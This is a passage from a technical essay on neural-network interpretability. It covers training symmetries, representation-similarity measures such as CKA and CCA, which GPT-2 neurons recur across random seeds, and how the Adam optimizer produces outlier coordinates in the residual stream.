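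The invertible transformations that a head's queries and keys allow have the same problem. Kim calculates that if the queries grow by a factor $c$ and the keys shrink by the same factor, one part of the change in the query-key map during a gradient step grows by a factor of $c^2$ and the other shrinks by $c^2$. Of these transformations, only rotations are symmetries of gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights.

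So networks trained from different seeds can share regularities that the function does not require, such as the similar sizes of paired query and key matrices. Rotations of the queries and keys leave these sizes unchanged, so this similarity can recur without contradicting the symmetry argument.

### Which premises hold in practice

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, list which parts of a training procedure respect which changes of coordinates. The changes they consider apply to a network's inputs, and the first weight matrix can absorb them. For a change inside the network, every matrix involved must meet the same conditions. The table adapts their list and adds gradient descent to the rows for reordering and sign flips, because these changes are special cases of rotations and reflections.

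| Change of coordinates | Starting weights | Optimizer | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Independent draws from one distribution | Gradient descent, AdaGrad, Adam | Sum of any power of the weights' sizes |
| Sign flips | Distribution symmetric about zero | Gradient descent, AdaGrad, Adam | Sum of any power of the weights' sizes |
| Rotations | Independent Gaussian draws | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Sum of squares |
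| Any invertible matrix | All zero | Newton's method | None |

The last row is mostly of theoretical interest. Newton's method is impractical for large networks, and only the first layer's weights start at zero, since a network whose weights were all zero would not learn properly.

For reordering neurons, all three premises hold in almost any ordinary training run. For Adam, Piven and colleagues require that the running averages start at zero, that interchangeable weights share the same settings, and that the stopping rule not depend on the order of the neurons. They add that if training switches off a fixed set of neurons throughout, only reorderings that preserve that set remain symmetries.

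The premise about the training step fails for rotations of the residual stream in most language models, because they are trained with Adam. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each coordinate, so a gradient of $(2, 1)$ produces a step proportional to $(1, 1)$. Rotating the axes by 45° turns the gradient into about $(0.71, 2.12)$, which also produces a step proportional to $(1, 1)$. Rotating $(1, 1)$ back gives about $(1.41, 0)$, a different direction from the original step. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) finds that SGD from Gaussian weights respects rotations, but establishes only that Adam and AdaGrad respect sign flips and permutations.

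The other two premises can also fail for rotations. PyTorch, a widely used software library, draws weights uniformly from an interval by default. A pair of such weights is uniformly distributed over a square, so rotating the pair changes its distribution. This failure is probably mild in high dimensions, where the weight vector's component along most directions is a sum of many independent terms and is therefore close to normally distributed.

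Normalisation gains are another obstacle. They stay separate from the other weights during training, and once the gains differ from each other, rotating the other weights changes the loss.

For models trained with Adam, the strict argument therefore shows only that the numbering of the residual-stream axes is arbitrary, since reordering the stream's coordinates is still a training symmetry. It does not show that the axes themselves fail to recur. Experiments with other optimizers suggest that Adam does make these axes special, but how much of this recurs across seeds is an empirical question.

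### Why symmetry cannot guarantee recurrence

The conclusion of the proof restricts only how probability is spread among networks that $G$ connects.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and training produces detectors for French and commas in half of all runs and detectors for digits and capital letters in the other half. Each detector is equally likely to appear in either neuron. This distribution is symmetric under reordering the neurons, yet two runs learn the same detectors only half the time and otherwise have none in common. With enough possible sets of detectors, recurrence could be arbitrarily rare.

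A privileged basis therefore removes an obstacle to recurrence but does not cause it. If neurons recur, the cause must be the data, the task or the optimizer. The symmetry argument is compatible with the low rate of recurrence that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, but it would also be compatible with a rate of 0 or 100 per cent.

Symmetry can still lead to positive predictions about averages. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) considers rotations of the input that leave the data distribution unchanged. The distribution of first-layer weights starts out unchanged by these rotations and stays that way throughout training. Suppose the data have a different variance along each principal direction, and flipping the sign of any one direction leaves the data distribution unchanged. The flip reverses the sign of the covariance between the weights along that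 direction and those along any other, so this covariance must be zero. The principal directions of the weights then align with those of the data in every seed. This regularity holds for the whole population of weights and does not imply that any single neuron recurs.

### How good a match chance produces

For random directions, one can estimate the best accidental match. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ and is close to normally distributed. The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $n$ candidates, about $n e^{-t^2/2}$ should exceed $t$, and this number falls to one at $t = \sqrt{2\ln n}$. The best cosine is therefore about

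$$c_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

The smallest GPT-2 model has $n = 3072$ neurons in each MLP layer and a stream of $d = 768$ dimensions, so the formula gives a baseline of 0.14. This is slightly too high at this size, where the true average is nearer 0.13. The baseline also depends on the search method. Counting strong negative matches doubles the number of candidates and raises the formula's result to 0.15. Picking the best of all $3072^2$ pairs between two layers raises it to 0.20.

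These figures assume that random directions spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions. Activations often vary mostly within far fewer dimensions, which makes accidental matches closer. If a layer's activations effectively occupied 50 dimensions, the formula would give 0.57 for 3,072 candidates. For correlations between activations, it is therefore safer to measure the baseline, for example by applying a random rotation to one network's activations and repeating the search.

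There is also a baseline for whole rotations. If $R$ is the rotation that best maps one network's stream onto another's, its distance from the identity matrix $I$ satisfies

$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation in many dimensions, the trace has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1. The distance is thus very close to $\sqrt{2d}$, or 39.2 for $d = 768$. Identical coordinates would give 0, and the largest possible value is $2\sqrt{d}$, or 55.4.

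A distance near $\sqrt{2d}$ shows that coordinates with the same index do not correspond, but it does not show that the axes are mixed. A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, so its trace averages 1 and its distance from the identity is also about 39.2. The entries of $R$ distinguish the two cases, because a permutation has a single 1 in each row, while a random rotation has entries of typical size 0.036.

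### Four ways to compare two networks

To compare two networks, researchers run both on the same $m$ inputs and record their activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per unit. They then subtract each column's mean from its entries. The measures below differ in which changes of coordinates leave the result the same.

One-to-one matching finds the pairing of units that makes the tables most alike. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, define the distance as

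$$\min_{P}\ \lVert X - YP\rVert_F,$$

where $P$ ranges over all permutation matrices. There are far too many permutations to try one by one, but standard algorithms find the best one efficiently. Using correlations instead of distances also removes any dependence on the scale of each unit, which suits ReLU neurons.

Procrustes alignment has the same form, except that an arbitrary rotation or reflection $R$ replaces $P$:

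$$\min_{R}\ \lVert X - YR\rVert_F.$$

Scaling one of the tables changes this distance, so Khosla and Williams first scale both to a total size of one.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relationships between inputs rather than units. The table $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, and a rotation leaves all of these unchanged. As defined by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, CKA measures how well two such tables agree:

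$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

It ranges from 0 to 1, and dividing by the two sizes removes any dependence on overall scale.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each of two networks such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this, keeping each new pair of sums uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, until no dimensions remain. The usual score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Multiplying either network's activations by an invertible matrix changes only the weights in these sums, so the score stays the same.

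| Measure | Changes of coordinates that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Reordering |
| Procrustes alignment | Rotations and reflections |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections and one common scaling |
| CCA | Any invertible matrix |

Preprocessing can alter these properties. SVCCA, a popular variant of CCA, first discards directions with little variance. Which directions have little variance depends on the scaling of the coordinates, so SVCCA as a whole lacks CCA's invariance, as Yao and colleagues point out.

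Measured similarity also depends on the matching rule. A simpler rule than one-to-one matching pairs each unit with its most similar partner and allows partners to be reused. Khosla and Williams describe two networks of three neurons each that have nothing in common, and a third network with six neurons. Under the simpler rule, both small networks match the large one perfectly, which wrongly suggests that they resemble each other. Their own measure, which lets units of differently sized networks share partners in fixed proportions, gives a similarity of 50 per cent between each small network and the large one.

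### Measures that ignore too little or too much

A measure that ignores too few changes of coordinates will miss real matches. Suppose one network's 768-dimensional stream is an exact rotation of another's, and activations vary equally in every direction. The correlation between coordinate $i$ of one and coordinate $j$ of the other is then an entry of the rotation matrix. Even the best match for each coordinate has a correlation of little more than 0.1, so one-to-one matching would make the networks look unrelated. Procrustes alignment would give a distance of zero and CKA a similarity of 1.

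A similarity measure that is unaffected by too many kinds of change to the activations will give high scores to representations that don't match. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the activations on those inputs are linearly independent, then a measure unaffected by any invertible matrix gives the same score whatever the activations are. This is because some invertible matrix turns any such set of activations into any other. CCA is such a measure, so with 500 texts and a stream of 768 dimensions, it could give a perfect score when comparing a trained model with random noise.

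They also tested how well each measure identifies corresponding layers. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer of another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time. CCA did so 1.4 per cent of the time when they averaged the correlations and 10.6 per cent when they averaged the squares, which is no better than guessing. The measures differed much less on transformers, where all of them did reasonably well.

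The measures give different results because CCA counts all directions equally, while CKA gives most weight to those with high variance, which is where the copies of the classifier agreed. This weighting can also make CKA overstate similarity. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 100, and each has 99 other directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other network. About half of each network's variance is then unshared, yet CKA is 0.99, while the average squared correlation from CCA is 0.01.

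Kornblith and colleagues justify CKA partly by symmetry. If the starting weights are Gaussian, inserting a fixed rotation after a layer's activations does not change the distribution of training runs, whereas inserting an arbitrary matrix does. They conclude that a similarity measure should ignore rotations but not all invertible matrices. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also raises a doubt about ignoring invertible matrices, because batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, applies such a matrix and changes how a network behaves.

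Khosla and Williams object that ignoring rotations discards too much, because nonlinearities act along particular axes. They illustrate this with the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, many of which detect edges. After a random rotation, the edge detectors largely disappear, but Procrustes alignment, CKA and CCA all treat the original and rotated filters as equivalent.

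The objection seems right for neurons. A rotation can be inserted after a ReLU without changing the network's output, because the next matrix can compensate for it, but the neurons before the rotation stay on their own axes. The symmetry that relates two ordinary training runs at that point is a reordering of the neurons, and being able to insert a rotation does not imply that the runs differ by one.

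Khosla and Williams also tested whether the axes themselves correspond. They took image classifiers trained from different seeds, gradually rotated one network's activations, and measured how well its units matched the other's. The match was best with no rotation and declined steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. A measure that ignores rotations would have stayed constant, so it could not have detected that these networks' neurons line up better than chance.

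## Neurons: a privileged basis permits recurrence but does not ensure it

Neurons are the best place to look for recurrence because the activation function fixes their axes. However, most neurons in a language model have no close counterpart when the model is retrained with a second seed.

### Early comparisons of image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different seeds. All four classified about 58.7 per cent of test photographs correctly. For each unit in one copy, the researchers looked for the unit in the same layer of another copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly. (A unit in a convolutional layer is one detector, which the network applies at every position in the image.)

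Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but others had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share of units without such a match was 17 per cent in the first convolutional layer, rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent in the next three, and fell to 75 per cent in the fifth.

Requiring each unit to have its own partner made some matches much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the copies may use different numbers of units for the same purpose. If one copy represents faces with six units and the other with five, one of the six will end up with an almost unrelated partner.

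They therefore also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other copy, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Reasonably good predictions required an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units in the two copies thus span similar subspaces (weighted sums of either group cover roughly the same directions), even where the individual units differ. If the copies had differed by a random rotation, predicting one first-layer unit would have required nearly all 96 units of the other copy.

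In the third to fifth layers, even unrestricted weighted sums predicted poorly, and the researchers did not fully understand why. Regrouping alone therefore does not explain the low match rates in those layers.

### Five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar search on language models, using five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in copy a, they computed its correlation with every neuron in every layer of copies b to e and kept the highest value from each copy. They counted only positive correlations, which is appropriate for GELU neurons because flipping a neuron's sign is not a symmetry.

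To measure how well the best candidate correlates by chance, they multiplied each layer's activations in the other copy by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation, and repeated the search. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two results, averaged over the other copies:

$$E_i = \tfrac14\sum_{m}\,(r_{im} - s_{im})$$

The sum runs over the four copies b to e. Here $r_{im}$ is the highest correlation between neuron $i$ and any neuron of copy $m$, and $s_{im}$ is the highest correlation between neuron $i$ and any coordinate of copy $m$ after the random rotation.

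This baseline tests the neuron basis because the rotation changes only the axes. The rotated layer has as many candidates as the original and contains the same information, because the rotation is reversible. If neurons were an arbitrary choice of axes, both searches would find equally good matches and the excess would be near zero. Suppose instead that a medical neuron has a counterpart in copy b with a correlation of 0.85. The rotation spreads that counterpart over thousands of coordinates, the best of which might correlate at 0.3, so the excess would be 0.55.

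In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small therefore has about 1,500 such neurons, more than GPT-2 medium, although it has little more than a third as many neurons overall.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that recurrence may decline as models grow, but note that this needs testing on larger models. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so something besides size in the two families' architecture or training must also contribute. The experiment gives little indication of what happens at the scale of current models, because training several copies of a large model just to compare their neurons is expensive.

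A neuron that matched well in one copy usually matched well in all of them. For each neuron, the researchers compared its best correlation in the most similar copy with its best correlation in the least similar one. The average gap was 0.05 over all neurons and 0.11 over those above the threshold. Matching neurons also tended to lie at similar depths. So there seems to be a fairly stable set of neurons that training produces each time, rather than a different set matching in each pair of copies.

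### What the recurring neurons do

Many of the recurring neurons have simple descriptions. The most common kind is active on one word or piece of a word, and occurs mostly in the first two layers. This group includes neurons for single letters, which Gurnee and colleagues found for 18 of the 26 letters. Other recurring neurons respond to the preceding token, to the position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals. Some respond to topics and places, including separate neurons for Canada, Japan and Latin America.

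Some neurons are easier to understand by their effect on the output. One raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening bracket. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the scores of related tokens become more common after the middle layer, and neurons that lower them outnumber them near the final layer. This pattern describes the population of neurons, so it can recur even where individual neurons do not.

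A stranger neuron, in the last layer of one copy, has large weights but hardly any direct effect on the token scores, because it adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that the final matrix mostly ignores. LayerNorm then divides the whole stream by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between the scores and makes the model's prediction less certain. Other neurons effectively switch off an attention head by increasing its attention to the first token, from which most heads copy very little.

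The recurring neurons also differ statistically from the rest. Their weights are large, which suggests that they are useful, because weight decay penalizes large weights. Their input biases are strongly negative, so they are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect a single, fairly rare property.

For most other neurons, the input to the activation function is close to normally distributed. A sum of many unrelated influences would have about this distribution, which may help explain why these neurons fail to match.

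### When they appear in training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used 5 million tokens of text to measure excess correlation in the five copies of GPT-2 small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The table gives the percentage of neurons above each of three thresholds.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
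|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

They compared copy a with one other copy at a time, rather than averaging over all four, which may be one reason their percentages are higher than the 4.16 per cent in the earlier study.

At each threshold, more than 80 per cent of the final share of recurring neurons was already present at the first checkpoint. Most recurring neurons therefore emerge in the first quarter of training, but exactly when is unknown because the study took no earlier measurements. Over 80 per cent of recurring neurons still met the criterion at later checkpoints, and more than 90 per cent did in the last two layers. Neurons in the middle layers were less stable.

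### Why most neurons have no counterpart

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A layer with 100 neurons can have only 100 perpendicular directions, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. If the network assigns a feature to each of these, every neuron helps represent several features, and reading off one feature picks up some interference from the others. The interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. A neuron may therefore respond to both cats and cars, which rarely appear in the same picture.

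Which features share a neuron may be largely a matter of chance, and then two seeds can represent the same features in different combinations. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out what this does to neuron matching. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of them. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lists of weights for a neuron in each network, scaled to length one. The correlation between the two neurons is then

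$$\rho = a\cdot b.$$

If one neuron represents a single feature and another mixes $n$ features equally, including that one, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four. The correlation is also 0.5 if one neuron combines features 1 and 2 and the other combines features 2 and 3. Two networks can therefore contain the same features without any pair of neurons correlating above 0.5. Reordering the neurons can't turn one of these arrangements into the other, so the mismatch is a real difference between the networks and not just a difference in coordinates.

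To test whether training produces such arrangements, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress and reconstruct 64 artificial features, each active a tenth of the time. Each network had 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and the two in a pair differed only in their random seeds. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features. Yet when the researchers compared how neurons combined the shared features, almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a score below 0.5. Separating the features with sparse autoencoders sharply raised the match between networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, which shared fewer features.

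The same check is not possible in GPT-2 because nobody has a list of its true features. But most GPT-2 neurons have near-normal inputs, which is what superposition would produce.

A feature can also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one network has a single neuron for French text, while another divides the feature among four neurons that also have other functions. Each of the four may correlate only moderately with the French neuron, even if a weighted sum of them matches it almost perfectly. Li and colleagues found such relationships in the early layers of their image classifiers, and a search for one-to-one matches will miss them.

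The effect of duplicate neurons on the count of recurring neurons depends on the matching rule. Gurnee and colleagues observed 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. If another copy of the model had only 90, a one-to-one rule would leave 15 without a proper partner. Their rule lets neurons share a partner, so duplicates do not lower the match rate and may inflate it, because each of the 105 counts separately. The number of distinct functions that recur is therefore smaller than the number of recurring neurons. However, few of the apparent duplicates have nearly identical weights, so they may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones.

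Finally, the threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. In the table above, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share of recurring neurons, and raising it to 0.6 more than halves the share. An excess correlation of 0.5 is also much stricter than a plain correlation of 0.5, because with a baseline of 0.3 the correlation must reach 0.8. The 83 per cent of first-layer units that matched in the image classifiers and the 1 to 5 per cent of neurons that matched in language models therefore measure different things.

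### Conditions under which neurons must match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that two ReLU networks must have the same neurons under certain conditions. They assume that a linear map plus a constant converts the inputs to one network's activation functions into those of the other, and that another such map does the same at the next layer.

A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its input crosses zero. The inputs to the next layer are weighted sums of these outputs, so they have kinks in the same places. The map between the two networks can't remove or create a kink, so both networks must have their kinks in the same places. This requires each neuron in one network to have a corresponding neuron in the other whose input crosses zero for the same network inputs. The inputs to the two neurons are then the same up to a scale factor.

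This argument covers only neurons used for the task. A neuron's input must cross zero on actual data, and the next layer must use its output. If a network of this design needs a minimum of $m$ such neurons to reach a given loss, and the layer has $d$ neurons in total, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's neurons must match. Harder tasks raise $m$ and therefore the guaranteed fraction. But if a layer has 4,096 neurons and the task requires only 400 of them, the theorem guarantees a match for just under 10 per cent.

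Real networks do not meet the conditions exactly. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, in which the guarantee weakens as the linear maps become less accurate. A further theorem shows that agreement at the last layer extends to the earlier layers if the networks have no redundant neurons. The near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2 make this condition doubtful for language models.

They also discuss measurements on copies of an AlexNet-like classifier, where a linear map predicts one copy's activations from another's quite well just before each nonlinearity and much less well just after it. If every neuron had a partner of the same sign in the other copy, the prediction would be equally good before and after the nonlinearity, because a ReLU preserves positive scalings. The drop suggests that the neurons of these classifiers correspond only in part, which fits the high share of unmatched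 units that Li and colleagues found in a similar network.

### Shared axes in vision networks and brains

Even so, axes in vision networks are far from arbitrary. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) compared individual people's brains with one another, artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives with one another, and brains with networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. The axes were consistent in all three comparisons. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a rotation test like the one that Khosla and Williams applied to image classifiers.

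Axes recur even in networks trained without information about which categories matter to people, so human labels do not explain the agreement. Khosla and colleagues suggest a different cause, having found that the shared axes let a system work with fewer active neurons, reduce the wiring that later stages need and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. If some axes are more useful than others, separate training runs may converge on them.

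De Varda and colleagues report that the existing axes of vision networks and sensory brain areas come much closer than those of language models to the best match any rotation could achieve. They suggest that language may require each internal state to serve many purposes at once, which would favour mixing features. But they measured language models in the residual stream, where no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the coordinates, so part of the difference may come from where they measured rather than from language itself.

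### Whether neurons are the wrong unit

Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of recurring neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are not the right unit for analysing most of what a network does. This inference combines the question of whether a neuron has a counterpart elsewhere with the question of its role in its own network, meaning what would happen if someone changed it. A neuron that responds to both French text and commas might have no counterpart in any other copy, and its own network could still depend on it. A low match rate does mean that a finding about one neuron will seldom transfer to another copy.

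One result seems to support the stronger conclusion. Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of the recurring neurons in GPT-2 small to zero, and the model's predictions changed substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that doing the same to all the other neurons changed little. If so, one could delete about 94 per cent of the model's MLP neurons with almost no effect on its predictions, which is hard to believe. Until someone repeats the experiment, it seems safer to conclude only that recurring neurons matter more than their small number suggests.

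Evidence that ordinary neurons have identifiable roles comes from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how it chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, left the top ones unchanged and fixed the rest at their average activation. About 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct form. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller than the circuits made of neurons.

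They also asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they identified small groups of neurons associated with Dallas, with Texas and with naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

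These experiments show that researchers can explain and control specific behaviour through individual neurons, whether or not those neurons recur. They used one trained copy of each model, so they provide no evidence that the same neurons would appear in a model trained with another seed. They also do not show that each neuron has only one function.

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons have a poor reputation partly because of where earlier studies measured them. Those studies often used the output of the MLP layer, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has converted the activations into residual-stream coordinates. In the verb experiment, circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times as large as circuits built from the neurons themselves. The researchers attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which gives the neurons a privileged basis that the output coordinates lack.

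## The residual stream: free to rotate by design, tied to axes by the optimizer

One can rotate the residual stream freely once the normalisation gains are folded away, so the architecture does not favour feature directions that lie near any one axis. In a stream of 1,280 dimensions, a typical coordinate of a feature's direction should be only about 3 per cent of the direction's length.

Tim Dettmers observed, however, that in large trained transformers a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues started from this observation in their work on privileged bases. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that such outliers emerge early in training and are particularly common in the residual stream.

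Outliers are a practical problem because engineers often store activations in low precision to save memory. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If these are spread evenly from −20 to 20, they lie about 2.7 apart, and nearly all ordinary values, which have a size of about 1, round to one of the two closest to zero. *OffQ* (2026) still describes outliers as a key difficulty for 4-bit models.

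### Kurtosis as a test for preferred axes

Elhage and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on a threshold for what counts as large. They chose kurtosis, which for a token's activation vector with coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and mean $\mu$ is

$$\kappa = \frac{\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

The fourth power makes $\kappa$ very sensitive to a few large values. For example, if 1,279 coordinates are draws from a standard normal distribution and one equals 20, $\kappa$ is about 74. Without the outlier it would be about 3.

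A kurtosis of 3 is also expected if no axis is special. One can pick a random direction in $d$ dimensions by drawing $d$ independent normal numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length one. So if features point in random directions relative to the axes, the coordinates of each feature look like normal draws. The activation vector is a weighted sum of features, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal, with a kurtosis of 3. For a single token, the measured kurtosis varies by about $\sqrt{24/d}$ by chance, which is 0.14 in 1,280 dimensions. Many papers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis, which has an expected value of 0 when no axis is special.

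A kurtosis far above 3 shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule this out. Elhage and colleagues note that features lying exactly on the axes would also give 3 if the features' activations were normally distributed.

### Ruling out the architecture

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter language model with 1,280 residual stream coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of these coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a fixed random rotation.

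The first suspected cause was LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction and separate gain for each dimension depend on the axes. Replacing it with RMSNorm with a single gain, which does not depend on the axes, produced a model that performed as well as the original and whose activations had tails at least as heavy.

The second possible cause was rounding. Computers lose digits when they add a small number to a large one, so it might help to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model left its loss almost unchanged, as described earlier, so the model did not need its large values to lie on the axes. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to rotate to store weights and activations in 4 bits. It first rotates a finished model, which spreads out the outliers without changing the output. The 4-bit model keeps 99 per cent of the original's accuracy on a set of standard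 tasks.

Rounding could still matter during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, every layer used the same rotation to read from the stream and its inverse to write back. In the other, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models reached about the same loss as the ordinary one. The table shows where the heavy tails appeared.

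| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates that the layers' weights use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | The same, since the coordinates coincide |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | Similar to the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers |

The result for the shared rotation follows from symmetry. The weights in that model receive the same inputs as in an ordinary model, and the rotation only changes the coordinates of the stream between layers. The outliers therefore reappear on the axes of the stored weights. With independent rotations, the layers have no common set of axes, and outliers barely develop. Outliers seem to develop only when many layers share the same axes.

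This suggested that the cause was Adam, which scales the update of each stored weight separately. Elhage and colleagues were tentative about this conclusion because they had reached it by elimination and had not trained a model with another optimizer.

### Adam and gradient descent compared

In a direct test of the optimizer's effect, researchers trained the same 12-million-parameter model with different optimizers on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

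This is good evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model, since the architecture and the data were the same in both runs. The experimenters called it conclusive, but one small model and one simple dataset cannot show that Adam is the only cause, or that replacing it would prevent outliers in a large model.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model and ordinary web text. All the models below used RMSNorm with a single gain. They also used a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights add up to less than one. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

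| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp scales each coordinate of the gradient as Adam does but keeps no running average of the gradient itself. Kaul and colleagues trained the SGD models eight times as long as the others, and the SGD model with momentum reached the lowest perplexity in the table. Outliers are therefore unnecessary for good predictions.

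Their own optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates each parameter's gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule and rotates the result back. It still has preferred axes, but these differ between weight matrices and none is an axis of the stream. This resembles the model with independent rotations and suggests that the cause is that layers share axes, rather than adaptive step sizes as such.

### What Adam leaves intact

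Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and a running average $v_t$ of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

It then changes the weights by $-\eta\, m_t/(\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square, the root and the division all act on each coordinate separately. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, by factors that are the same for every coordinate.)

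Reordering the coordinates of the gradient reorders $m_t$, $v_t$ and the update in the same way. Flipping the sign of a coordinate flips the sign of its entry in $m_t$ and leaves $v_t$ unchanged, so the update for that coordinate also flips. A general rotation of the gradient does not rotate the update in the same way, because it mixes coordinates that Adam squares separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) identifies reorderings and sign flips as the special rotations that do carry over to Adam's update.

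In the residual stream, an outlier is therefore exactly as likely at coordinate 17 as at coordinate 905. If two independent runs each have 40 outlier coordinates in a stream of 1,280 dimensions, they should share $40 \times 40/1280 = 1.25$ of them on average. One or two shared coordinates would therefore not be evidence of recurrence.

Symmetry does not imply that outliers will occur. On Adam's first step, every coordinate with a clearly nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount, $\eta$. A vector whose entries all have the same magnitude is as far from the axes as possible, and its kurtosis is about 1 if positive and negative entries balance. Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, but something else about training must explain why a few coordinates grow so large. Experiments are the basis for expecting every Adam-trained model of the usual design to have some outlier coordinates.

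### Outlier coordinates in different runs

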